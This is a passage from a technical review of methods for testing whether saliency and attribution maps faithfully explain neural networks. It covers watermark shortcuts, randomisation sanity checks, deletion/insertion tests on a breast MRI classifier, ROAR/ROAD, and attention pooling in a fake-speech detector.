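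Multiplication by brightness is a separate problem, which Clark and colleagues isolated well by training new networks on pictures with an inverted coding, in which 1 stood for dark and 0 for bright. The new networks were about as accurate as the originals. But with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, adding the watermark now lowered the ratio instead of raising it. With integrated gradients, it also lowered the ratio in the confounded and balanced networks, but made no visible difference in the networks trained without watermarks. With deconvolution and LRP-αβ, it still raised the ratio.

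A one-pixel example shows how this can happen. Suppose the slope is 0.5 and the watermark brightens the pixel from 0.4 to 0.8. The pixel's credit, which is the slope times its value, rises from 0.2 to 0.4. In the inverted coding, the slope is −0.5 and the pixel goes from 0.6 to 0.2, so its absolute credit falls from 0.3 to 0.1. The two models make identical predictions for every picture, but the credit differs because a baseline of zero means black in one coding and white in the other. Each score can be right relative to its own baseline, but a reader who wants to know about the watermark isn't interested in a comparison with black or white.

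The results may also depend on the settings. Clark and colleagues kept the software's defaults, partly because tuning a method normally requires knowing the right answer, and they used one simple type of network. The two LRP variants reacted in opposite ways to inverted colours, which shows how much can depend on such choices. The study also did not repeat the 2019 case exactly. Lapuschkin and colleagues used the αβ variant, with the same settings, on their deep network, but they used a different set of rules on the classifier that relied on the tag.

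The earlier comparison is some evidence that the tag's salience does not fully explain why a map marks it. Both models received the same horse picture with the same tag, but only one map marked the tag. The tag's visibility cannot explain this difference, though the different LRP rules may explain part of it. When the researchers removed the tag, neither the network's map nor its output changed.

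### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Clark and colleagues already have each test picture with and without the watermark, so they could easily add the missing measurement of how much the watermark changes each network's score on each picture. They could then compare that change with the credit the maps give the watermark. If the maps are faithful, credit should be high where the score changes a lot and near zero where it does not. If salience drives the maps, credit should follow the watermark's brightness and contrast, regardless of how much the score changes.

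The comparison should use signed credit, summed over the watermark, as well as absolute values. It should also test several watermarks, including a dark one, and include networks penalized during training for scoring the two versions of a picture differently. Such networks would have almost no overall response to the watermark, so any large signed total would be an error.

With integrated gradients, one could also use the plain picture as the baseline for the watermarked one. Only the watermark's pixels would differ, so by completeness their scores would add up to the watermark's effect on the output. A researcher could get the same total by running the network on both pictures and subtracting the outputs, but the map could still show which parts of the watermark mattered.

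### Replacing the learned weights with random ones

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had earlier tested a simpler question, whether a map changes if the network loses everything it learned. They made a map from a trained network, replaced the weights of its top layer with random numbers and made the map again. They continued downward layer by layer until the whole network was random. In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others trained. They tested a large photograph classifier, Inception v3, in 17 steps, and smaller networks that classified handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

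The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values at each rectifier, gave almost the same map no matter how much of the network was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided map by the Grad-CAM map, did the same. These maps looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, but they would not have helped find a fault in the weights.

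For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether pixels were ranked by absolute or signed score. After many layers had been randomized, the outline of a bird was still visible in the maps, and the ranking by absolute score was still similar to the original. But the ranking by signed score lost its correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

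A four-pixel example shows why. Suppose the pixel values are 0, 0, 0.9 and 0.8, as in a digit on a black background. With gradients of 0.5, −0.3, 0.4 and −0.6, gradient times input gives 0, 0, 0.36 and −0.48. With random gradients of −0.2, 0.7, −0.5 and 0.3, it gives 0, 0, −0.45 and 0.24. The signs flip, but both maps mark only the last two pixels, because the background pixels are 0 and the product is therefore zero for any network.

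Adebayo and colleagues also ran a test much closer to the watermark experiment. They shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise more than 95% of them. Since the labels had no connection with the pictures' contents, these networks could only guess on new pictures. The integrated gradients and gradient times input maps still showed the shape of the digit, and the researchers warned that an analyst could mistake them for legitimate explanations. As in *Feature salience*, the test pictures stayed the same while the training data changed, and absolute scores hid most of the difference.

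### What a resemblance to edges shows

Both studies compared the maps with edge filters. Clark and colleagues used the Laplace filter, which adds the values of a pixel's four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel's own value. The result is zero where the brightness is uniform and large at a sharp boundary. In the watermark experiment, the filter gave a ratio of 1.58 on watermarked dog pictures, close to the ratios most methods gave for the balanced networks.

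A ratio of about 1.6 is therefore possible without any information about a network, so the ratio alone cannot be evidence of what a network learned. The maps may still depend on the network, because a network may use an animal's edges as evidence, and a faithful map would then also resemble the output of an edge filter.

Adebayo and colleagues give another reason for the resemblance, using a network with a single convolutional filter. The filter computes a weighted sum of each 3 × 3 block of pixels, a rectifier sets the negative sums to zero, and the network adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine sums that include it are positive. In a uniform area, all nine have the same sign, so neighbouring pixels have the same gradient. At an edge, some sums change sign, so the gradient changes too. The gradient therefore outlines objects even when the filter is random,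 and it correctly describes the function the network computes.

Inverting the colours helps to distinguish edges from brightness because it leaves the absolute output of the Laplace filter unchanged. The inversion reversed the watermark's effect on Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, so those two methods must have responded more to pixel values than to edges. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ assigned extra importance to the watermark with both the original and inverted colours, as expected if they respond mainly to edges.

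### Criticism of the randomisation test

The test became a common requirement. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* calls it a necessary condition that even the simplest explanation method should meet, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies it to networks that locate objects as well as name them. Researchers also began to design methods to pass it. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows that LRP maps kept the structure of a bird after several blocks of the network were randomized, and presents modified versions of LRP and gradient times input that remove much of this structure.

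Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argued in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the test should not be used to rank methods. Several of them had helped develop LRP, which tends to do badly on the test, but their arguments can be checked independently.

One concerns the structural similarity index, a common measure of how alike two images are. For maps A and B, it includes the factor

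(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. With variances of 1 and C = 0.01, two identical maps give 1, while two unrelated maps give 0.01/2.01, or about 0.005. A method that drew fresh random noise each time would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradient maps of deep networks are noisy, which may explain some of their success on the test.

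The other argument is that a faithful map should sometimes stay similar after randomisation. Write the network as g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower layers and g is the upper ones. If φ does not respond to a patch of grass, the output cannot depend on that patch, whatever g is, so the map should give the grass no credit even after g is randomised. Binder and colleagues kept the lower layers of a VGG-16 network and randomised the rest five times. In the LRP maps, grass and the surface of a lake were irrelevant both before and after randomisation. In ResNet-34, connections that skip over layers let so much of the signal through that randomising one layer left the outputs for 1,000 classes clearly correlated with the originals.

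Binder and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation and several LRP variants beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients on a test that covered parts of the picture with a blurred copy. The two kinds of test can therefore disagree, but this result doesn't show that guided backpropagation's maps depend on what the model learned. A map that traces outlines could do well on a covering test just because the evidence in photographs is often where the outlines are.

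Critics have suggested several changes to the procedure. Earlier work cited by Binder and colleagues shows that integrated gradients passes if one keeps the signs, and that whether a method passes can depend on the task and the network. Randomising all the weights, not just those in the upper layers, avoids the problem with φ because nothing learned is left in the lower layers. None of these changes prevents noise from passing.

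### A video study in which every method passed

Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, used full randomisation on VideoMamba networks, which classify video clips by processing them in sequence and accumulating information in an internal state. They compared their own method, READ, with integrated gradients, Layer-CAM (a relative of Grad-CAM) and MambaLRP, a version of LRP for this type of network. For each method, they also compared the maps for the predicted class and the second most likely one, and counted how often the first frame of a clip got the most credit. The results below are for one dataset of people handling objects and one network size.

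| Method | Correlation after randomising all weights | Correlation between maps for the top two classes | Clips in which the first frame got the most credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-CAM | 0.06 | 0.71 | 89.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.01 | 0.32 | 10.7% |
| MambaLRP | 0.05 | 0.70 | 35.7% |
| READ | 0.06 | 0.45 | 6.7% |

All four methods passed the randomisation test, with almost no correlation between the maps from before and after randomisation. They differed widely on the other measures. Layer-CAM ranked the first frame highest in nine out of ten clips, whereas chance would give about 6%, since each clip has 16 frames.

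A high correlation between the maps for the top two classes may be reasonable, since similar actions involve the same hands and objects. But when Trędowicz and colleagues compared the maps for the predicted class and a random other class, Layer-CAM's still correlated at 0.70 to 0.77 across three datasets and three network sizes, while MambaLRP's correlations were between −0.14 and 0.02. Layer-CAM evidently highlights much the same places whichever class the map is for.

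Layer-CAM may favor the first frame because, in one of its two passes, the network runs through the clip backward and reads its internal state just after that frame, whose trace has had the least time to fade. The network might really depend more on that frame. But in deletion and insertion tests on whole frames, Layer-CAM's ranking did worse than MambaLRP's and READ's on all three datasets, so much of its preference is probably an error.

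The study also included a map of random noise. It got the worst possible score on randomisation, a correlation of 1.00, because the researchers used the same noise for the trained and the randomised network. If they had drawn new noise for each network, the correlation would have been near zero, and the noise map would have passed along with the other methods.

### Why passing is necessary but weak

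A method whose maps never change with the weights cannot show what a particular network depends on, so failing the test completely, as guided backpropagation does, is a good reason to reject it for that purpose. Passing the test shows only that the weights affect the map somehow. Flipping a correct gradient map left to right makes it mark the wrong side of the picture, but the flipped map passes equally well because it changes as much as the original when the weights are randomized. The low correlations in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) therefore cannot support its conclusion that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees".

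Telling a trained network from a random one is also an easy test. In practice, people have to tell apart two trained networks that both work, one of which has learned a shortcut. Integrated gradients had the lowest correlation after randomisation in the video study, 0.01. But in the watermark study, with absolute scores, its average ratio on dog pictures was lower for networks that had learned the shortcut (1.80) than for networks that could not have learned it (2.31).

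## Breast MRI: tests that delete or restore image regions

A map can pass the randomisation test and still mark regions that the network ignores. Deletion and insertion tests check for this directly by altering the marked regions and measuring the same network's output. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) applied both tests to a network that classifies breast MRI scans, and repeated the deletion test with several ways of deleting regions.

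### The classifier and its maps

The public dataset contains 1,022 scans of single breasts, each labelled as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. Each scan is a stack of two-dimensional slices. The network, a Medical Slice Transformer, cuts every slice into square patches. A pretrained transformer summarises each slice, and a second transformer merges the summaries into probabilities for the three classes. The network classified 57% of the 116 test scans correctly. The ranking of methods could differ for a stronger network, although a faithful map should describe a mediocre network as well as a good one.

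Each transformer layer uses attention weights to mix information between patches, and an extra entry called the classification token collects information for the prediction. The seven methods use these weights, gradients or both:

| Method | How it scores a patch | Tied to one class? |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | The weight the classification token gives it in the last layer | No |
| Attention rollout | Attention weights combined across all layers | No |
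| Grad-SAM | Attention weights times the gradient of the class score | Yes |
| Gradient attention rollout | Rollout that includes the gradients | Yes |
| GMAR | Rollout that uses gradients to weight parallel sets of attention weights | Yes |
| Grad-CAM | Activations, weighted by gradients averaged over the patches | Yes |
| HiResCAM | Activations times the gradient at that patch, with no averaging first | Yes |

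The first two methods give a separate map for each slice, so Poolpol and colleagues multiplied each map by the weight the second transformer gave that slice. They then interpolated all the maps to get one score per patch.

### From a map to a curve

Both tests altered 5% of the patches at a time, in the order of the map's scores, and recorded the network's confidence in a class after each step. The result is the area under the confidence curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

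An invented example with steps of 25% shows the calculation for two maps of one malignant scan:

| Share deleted | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, map A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Confidence, map B | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

For each step, take the average of the confidence before and after, and multiply by the step's width:

A: 0.25 × (0.70 + 0.475 + 0.425 + 0.35) = 0.4875
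B: 0.25 × (0.75 + 0.475 + 0.325 + 0.30) = 0.4625

Map B has the better score overall, but map A has the better (lower) score over the first step alone, 0.175 against 0.1875, because it ranks the most influential quarter of the scan highest.

A similar reversal appeared in the MRI study. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout tied on deletion, where lower is better, at 0.336. Over the first 30% of the deletions, where the largest possible area is 0.3, rollout scored better, with 0.110 to Grad-CAM's 0.117. On insertion, where higher is better, Grad-CAM scored 0.637 and rollout 0.621. The confidence intervals overlapped in all three comparisons, so none of them establishes that either method is better.

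### What the replacement value changed

Poolpol and colleagues tried four options for a deleted patch. They had rescaled the scans to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their "black" and "white" patches had values of −10 and 10, outside the range of any test scan. The third option was the lowest intensity in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, leaves the intensities alone and blocks the patch inside the transformer, so that it contributes nothing to the computation. These are the deletion scores, averaged over the three classes:

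| Map | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.376 | 0.369 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |

With black patches, the best map beat a random order by only 0.009, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the best maps beat random by 0.176.

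The scores in the black column are all close to one third, and the reason may be that the network stopped responding to the scan itself after the first few black patches. If it gave the same output for every scan, say 0.7 for no lesion, 0.2 for benign and 0.1 for malignant, the average over the three classes would be one third. Any other constant output would give the same average, because the three probabilities add up to 1.

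Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement, but their results support a narrower claim. Rollout and Grad-CAM always took the top two places and were never more than 0.010 apart. Rollout was first with black patches, and Grad-CAM was first with white patches and with the lowest intensity. Lower down, Grad-SAM and GMAR changed places. The study also reports a second score for GMAR under attention masking, 0.445, which would put it behind HiResCAM instead of ahead. The replacement had a much larger effect on how far the maps were from a random order than on their ranking.

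For the rest of the study, they used attention masking because it removes a patch completely. That is a good reason, although a scan with missing patches may still be unfamiliar to the network, and the technique works only for transformers. They also note that attention masking separates the methods more clearly, which is weaker support because a test can separate methods for the wrong reasons.

### Maps for one class and maps for all classes

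Attention weights are the same whichever class is being explained, which puts attention maps at a disadvantage in these tests. Suppose one patch raises the score for "malignant" by 2 and another lowers it by 2. A deletion test that tracks confidence in "malignant" should remove the first patch early and the second one last. A gradient map for that class can rank them this way, but an attention map may rank both high because both affect the network's output.

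To compare the methods on equal terms, Poolpol and colleagues made class-agnostic versions of the gradient methods by averaging each method's maps over the three classes. They used absolute gradients so that evidence for and against a class would not cancel. The scores below are for attention masking:

| Map | Deletion, one class | Deletion, all classes | Insertion, one class | Insertion, all classes |
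|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 | 0.637 | 0.528 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 | 0.621 | 0.537 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 | 0.525 | 0.539 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 | 0.583 | 0.568 |
| GMAR | 0.445 | 0.444 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Last-layer attention | – | 0.407 | – | 0.562 |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.413 | – | 0.565 |

Without class information, Grad-CAM fell from joint first to last on the deletion test, and from well ahead of last-layer attention to well behind it. Poolpol and colleagues infer that part of the advantage of class-specific methods comes from using class information. This is plausible, but the versions without class information also replaced the usual treatment of negative values, which may explain some of Grad-CAM's fall.

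The maps' appearance was a poor guide to their scores. In the malignant scan shown in the study, every class-specific method marked the lesion. Grad-CAM had the most diffuse map, even though it was one of the two best methods on the deletion test.

### Images unlike the training data

Deleting part of an image can make it unlike the training data (out-of-distribution), which may explain some of the resulting fall in the network's confidence.

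In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.5%. The damaged photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and the original network's accuracy fell mostly because it had not been trained on such images.

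Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, compared attribution methods on a photograph classifier using 11 kinds of replacement. The methods' ranking on the deletion test changed greatly with the replacement, while their ranking on the insertion test was much more stable. The insertion ranking may still be misleading. An insertion test starts from a completely replaced image, and on average 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, judged by the network's own activations. The test may therefore favour whichever map makes the image resemble the training data soonest. The network also assigned classes with high confidence to most of the completely replaced images, so these images were not neutral starting points.

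The choice of replacement for deleted features can determine which attribution method scores best, even for a linear model. Picard and colleagues prove that if deleting a feature means setting it to zero, gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE (which averages the outputs for many random masks) all give the best deletion order. If deleting means adding uniform random noise, the best order depends only on the weights, which favours the gradient. Both tests are valid, but they measure different things. In the earlier investment example, setting the first investment to zero lowers the prediction more than setting the second to zero, but adding a small amount to the second changes the prediction more than adding the same amount to the first.

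But more realistic replacements can make a faithful map score badly. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, and the map marks the snow. Software that fills gaps to match their surroundings will replace the snow with more snow. The output will hardly change, which counts against the map.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed a fix called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. Their method makes a map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better map. The altered images are no longer unfamiliar, because the new network has trained on images like them.

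The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than removing random pixels. Two methods that combine the maps of 15 noisy copies of an image, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did much better than random.

However, ROAR measures the accuracy of new networks, not of the one the maps describe. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original network too. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as mainly indicating whether a method finds the dataset's key features.

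A version of the heartbeat example with three channels shows how the two can differ. Let

x₁ = s + d
x₂ = 2s + d
x₃ = d,

and give each channel a little noise of its own, equally strong in all three. The best decoder is very nearly (x₂ − x₃)/2, which recovers s. Setting x₃ to zero changes its output to s + d/2, so this decoder depends on x₃. But a decoder trained without x₃ can use x₂ − x₁, which also recovers s. ROAR would therefore find that x₃ hardly matters. This is right about the data and wrong about the original decoder.

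The artificial data that Hooker and colleagues used to justify retraining have the same structure. Four of the 16 features contained the signal, and all 16 contained a shared disturbance. When they removed the 12 uninformative features first, the original linear model quickly lost accuracy, while retrained models lost none until they started removing the informative features. The 12 features are suppressors. The original model used them to cancel the disturbance, so the test without retraining correctly showed that the model depended on them. Hooker and colleagues instead took the result as evidence that a test without retraining gives a good score to a completely wrong ranking.

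### ROAD and the shape of the gap

Another problem with retraining is that the new network can learn from the shape or position of the deleted area. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A good map marks the object, so the deleted area is always where the object was, and the new network can use it to get the answer. Accuracy then stays high, so the good map gets a bad score.

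Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained networks on the masks alone, which mark the pixels a map would delete but don't show what was in them. Networks trained on some methods' masks reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for networks trained on the full photographs.

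Their alternative, remove-and-debias (ROAD), makes the gaps harder to detect. It replaces each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with the four direct neighbours weighted 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. If the neighbours are missing too, it solves for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't learn to recognise the averages.

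With this filling, the rankings of eight attribution methods depended less on whether the test removed the most or the least important pixels first. The rank correlation between the two orders rose from −0.01 to 0.61 with retraining, and from 0.01 to 0.58 without. Rankings with and without retraining also agreed closely, with correlations of 0.84 for one order and 0.94 for the other, compared with 0.15 and 0.09 for a fixed colour. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining, so ROAD again measures the original network. This cut the time to test one method from about 65 minutes to 33 seconds. Agreement between the tests is evidence that they are consistent, but they could still share a bias.

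Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found such a bias. First they compared two ways of deleting pixels from bird photographs without consulting any network. Retrained networks were right 71% of the time when half of each photograph was deleted as scattered random pixels, but 28% of the time when half was deleted as one random rectangle. The neighbours of scattered deleted pixels reveal most of what is missing, while a rectangle can remove a whole bird. ROAR would score the rectangle as a far better explanation, although neither choice of pixels contains any information about a network.

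They then blurred real attribution maps, which makes the deleted areas more compact. Blurring lowered average accuracy, and so improved the score, in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD. Because the blurring used only the map, it could not have added information about the network, so the better scores are not evidence that the blurred maps contain more of it. Blurring may still have made existing information more useful, for example by averaging out noise between neighbouring pixels, so the improvement is not always spurious. The same bias towards compact deletions may explain part of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which Hooker and colleagues had noticed tended to remove whole objects.

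### Recent recommendations

Researchers have not agreed on a single replacement for deleted regions. Picard and colleagues want one that removes information without making the image too unfamiliar, and they find that the usual choices that do better on one aim do worse on the other. For each network, they propose computing a replacement image that brings the activations feeding its last layer close to zero. In their tests, this balanced the two aims better. But an image that produces almost no activation as a whole may produce more when a piece of it sits next to part of a photograph.

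Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, compromise between retraining the network and leaving it alone. They train the existing network a little further on randomly masked inputs. During testing, they never delete more of an input than was masked in this training. All the attribution methods share the same adjusted network, which still differs slightly from the original, and the random masks can't reveal the class. To check their method, they degraded explanations by known amounts. It ranked these explanations more accurately than earlier tests did.

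In a 2026 revision of their paper, Song and colleagues advise against ranking methods by ROAR alone and recommend reporting each map's smoothness alongside its score. The MRI study also advises against comparing class-specific maps with class-agnostic ones. Practice still varies, and *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) uses the dataset's average colour as the replacement for both deletion and insertion. With a single replacement, a map's insertion score is the deletion score of the same map in reverse order, so the two tests share any bias the replacement has.

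### Methods built for the test

Some methods have an advantage because their scores come from the same operation as the test. For example, occlusion with black squares will do well on a test that deletes regions with black squares. Sarpong and Commey similarly note that any method with completeness automatically passes a test of whether a map's scores add up to the change in output.

Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, go further and train a network to produce maps with good deletion and insertion scores. For each photograph, the training procedure deletes and restores regions in the map's order, runs the classifier on the results, and adjusts the map-producing network to reduce the deletion area minus the insertion area. Ordinary sorting gives no useful gradient, so they use a soft ranking in which a region can be partly deleted.

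For one ImageNet classifier, the method beat the best rival on deletion (0.138 against 0.142, where lower is better) but lost on insertion (0.611 against 0.638, where higher is better). After three more training steps on each test image, using the same objective, it won on both, with 0.121 and 0.649. This shows that the optimisation works, but it is weak evidence that the maps explain the classifier better, because the method had been trained on the same images and scores used in the comparison.

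The method may also find deletions that confuse the classifier instead of removing its evidence. Schinagl and colleagues warn that training on single pixels could exploit the classifier's weaknesses, so they rank larger regions and vary the grid. Their method came first on ROAD and nearly matched the best method at outlining objects, but ROAD is another deletion test, and outlining objects measures plausibility.

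In a more independent check, the researchers trained a classifier further on photographs, adding a white circle to every picture of sunglasses. Its accuracy on sunglasses with the circle rose to 100%. The map-drawing network had not been trained on pictures with the circle, and its first map missed it, but a few training steps using the altered classifier moved the map towards it. This is better evidence because the researchers knew about the shortcut in advance, but the published demonstration includes only a few pictures.

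Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, also train a network on these curves. They argue that optimising the areas under the curves directly is the principled choice if those areas are what one means by faithfulness. To avoid fitting the network to one replacement, they train it with black, blurred and noisy replacements. Changing the replacement in the test changed the scores considerably, from 0.261 to 0.466 for their own method on one classifier, but their method stayed ahead of the two rivals in that comparison. It had been trained with all three test replacements, however, so the comparison does not show how it would perform with an unfamiliar one.

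One of Schinagl and colleagues' experiments suggests that a good score may reveal little about a particular network. They used a map-drawing network trained for one classifier to explain another classifier on photographs it got right. The difference between insertion and deletion was 0.650, about nine tenths of the 0.715 for maps from a network trained for that classifier. The borrowed maps may be largely correct, though, because the two classifiers probably rely on much the same parts of objects.

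## Attention pooling over speech-model layers, tissue patches and lung sounds

To make attention maps of breast MRI scans, Poolpol and colleagues multiplied each slice's map by the attention weight the network gave that slice, which treats the weight as a measure of how much the slice counts. Many other networks use attention pooling, a learned weighted average, to combine layers, image patches or moments in a recording, and people often read those weights the same way.

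### Why a weight is not a contribution

Suppose a network has turned each item in a set into a vector zⱼ. A small scoring function ψ gives each item a number uⱼ = ψ(zⱼ), and a function called softmax turns these numbers into positive weights that add up to 1:

aⱼ = exp(uⱼ) / Σ exp(uₖ).

The pooled vector is the weighted average

Z = Σ aⱼzⱼ,

and a classifier makes its prediction from Z. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2018), which brought attention pooling to tasks where one label covers a whole set of items, presented it as giving insight into each item's contribution to the label.

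If the classifier is linear, with readout weights w, its score is

F = w·Z = Σ aⱼsⱼ, where sⱼ = w·zⱼ.

Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026) point out in *CAR-MIL* that sⱼ is the score the network would give if item j were the only one in the set. An item's contribution to F is aⱼsⱼ, so the attention weight is only one of its two factors. When the classifier is not linear, the gradient of the score can replace w, as in some work on detecting AI-generated photographs.

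Suppose item A has the vector (0, 1) and an attention weight of 0.9, and item B has the vector (5, 0) and a weight of 0.1. With a readout of (1, 0), the score is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, and all of it comes from B, the item with the smaller weight.

Now remove A and rescale the remaining weight so that it is 1 again. The score rises from 0.5 to 5. In general, removing item j and rescaling the other weights changes the score by

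aⱼ(F − sⱼ) / (1 − aⱼ).

| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Score if it were the only item | 0 | 5 |
| Contribution to the score | 0 | 0.5 |
| Change in the score when one removes it | +4.5 | −0.5 |

A contributes nothing, but removing it changes the score nine times as much as removing B does, because A takes up weight that would otherwise go to B. The contributions show which item contains what the classifier detects, and the last row shows what would happen if an item were missing. The weights show neither, although here they happen to rank the items in the same order as the size of the removal effect.

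### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers first argued over whether attention explains a model's predictions in work on language models. According to Won's *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026), Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) showed that one can alter a model's attention weights without changing its predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*, which Won says refined the claim without overturning it. Later work, including a 2022 paper by Liu and colleagues, made the gap between attention and causal contribution testable.

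The pooling formula shows how far the 2019 finding applies. If A and B both scored 5 on their own, every pair of weights would give a total of 5, so the weights could not explain the score. In the original example, changing the weights from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5) raises the score from 0.5 to 2.5. The output there depends on the weights, but it would still be wrong to conclude from A's weight of 0.9 that A supplied most of the score. Weights can therefore affect the prediction without ranking the items by importance.

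*Is Attention Interpretation?* (2022) reports that, in the language studies, attention agreed imperfectly with other measures of importance and results varied by task. It also notes that it is hard to establish which words in a text are truly important. Later studies have tried to avoid this difficulty by removing items from a trained network or by building data in which the right answer is known.

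### A detector of fake speech

Won used removal to test a detector of fake voices. Such detectors face synthetic attacks, in which software generates the speech or converts one person's voice into another's, and replay attacks, in which someone plays a genuine recording through a loudspeaker.

The detector combines a large pretrained speech network, WavLM, with 152 acoustic measurements, such as the irregularity of the vocal folds' vibration and the energy in each frequency band. It works in four steps:

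1. For each of 13 WavLM layers, numbers 6 to 18, the detector averages the layer's activity over time, adds its standard deviation, and turns the result into one vector.
2. It divides the acoustic measurements into six groups and turns each group into a query, a vector that it compares with the 13 layer vectors to get attention weights.
3. Each query produces a weighted sum of the layers, and the detector averages the six results. The weights form a map with six rows and 13 columns.
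4. The detector joins this average to a plain average of the 13 layer vectors, and a classifier uses both to decide whether the speech is genuine.

The plain average in the last step gives every layer a weight of 1/13, whatever the attention map looks like.

Won first set the whole output of the attention path to zero in the trained detector, leaving only the plain average. The table gives the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes the detector accepts equals the share of genuine recordings it rejects.

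| Attack | Full detector | Attention path removed | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic speech | 2.19% | 1.52% | −0.67 (−0.83 to −0.39) |
| Replayed speech | 2.00% | 2.76% | +0.76 (+0.53 to +1.07) |

The attention path improves detection of replayed speech but worsens detection of synthetic speech. It did the most harm on the synthesis system that was hardest to detect, where removing the path lowered the error rate of 8.95% by 2.65 percentage points. Removing it lowered the error rate for ten of the 13 systems, made no difference for two and raised it slightly for one.

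Won attributes the benefit to the acoustic measurements. Replaying a recording leaves traces of the loudspeaker, microphone and room, which WavLM learns to ignore because it is trained to predict the content of speech. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the measurements. In Won's equations, the attention path outputs a weighted sum of WavLM layers, and the measurements only set the weights. Zeroing the path therefore also removes information that comes from WavLM. To test the measurements alone, one could keep the path and give every recording the same average queries.

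#### A stable map

Won then tested the attention map's stability by randomly resampling the test recordings 200 times. The average maps from these resamplings had a mean rank correlation of 0.99 with one another, and the same cell always received the most attention. The weights were concentrated on layers 6 to 8.

This stability doesn't show that the individual maps are similar, because an average over thousands of recordings hardly moves even if they differ a lot. Suppose a cell's weight has a mean of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.05 across recordings. Its average over 4,000 recordings would have a standard error of 0.0008, or 1% of the weight. Won measured a typical variation of 1.4%. The test also used a single trained network, so it could not show whether retraining would give the same map.

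#### Removing one layer at a time

To test whether the map is faithful, Won set one layer at a time to zero in the attention path, recorded how much the error rate rose, and compared the increases with the layers' attention weights. For replayed speech, the rank correlation was +0.62 (p = 0.03), so zeroing a layer with more attention tended to raise the error rate more. For synthetic speech, it was −0.28 (p = 0.35), which is compatible with no relationship. Won concludes that the map is faithful for replayed speech but finds no grounds for trusting it for synthetic speech.

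The result for replayed speech is encouraging but not strong. Each correlation rests on only 13 points, and a rough calculation gives a 95% range of about 0.1 to 0.9 for replayed speech and −0.7 to 0.3 for synthetic speech. The points are also not fully independent, because neighbouring layers resemble each other, and Won did not correct the p-value of 0.03 for running two tests.

A zeroed layer also still gets a share of the attention, unlike a removed one. Its uⱼ, which is the query multiplied by the layer's vector, becomes 0, and softmax turns that 0 into a positive weight. In the example with A and B, suppose A's number is 2.2 and B's is 0, which gives weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Zeroing A lowers its number to 0, so each item gets half the weight and the score becomes 2.5, whereas removing A would make it 5. The size of this effect depends on the layer, so it could distort the ranking.

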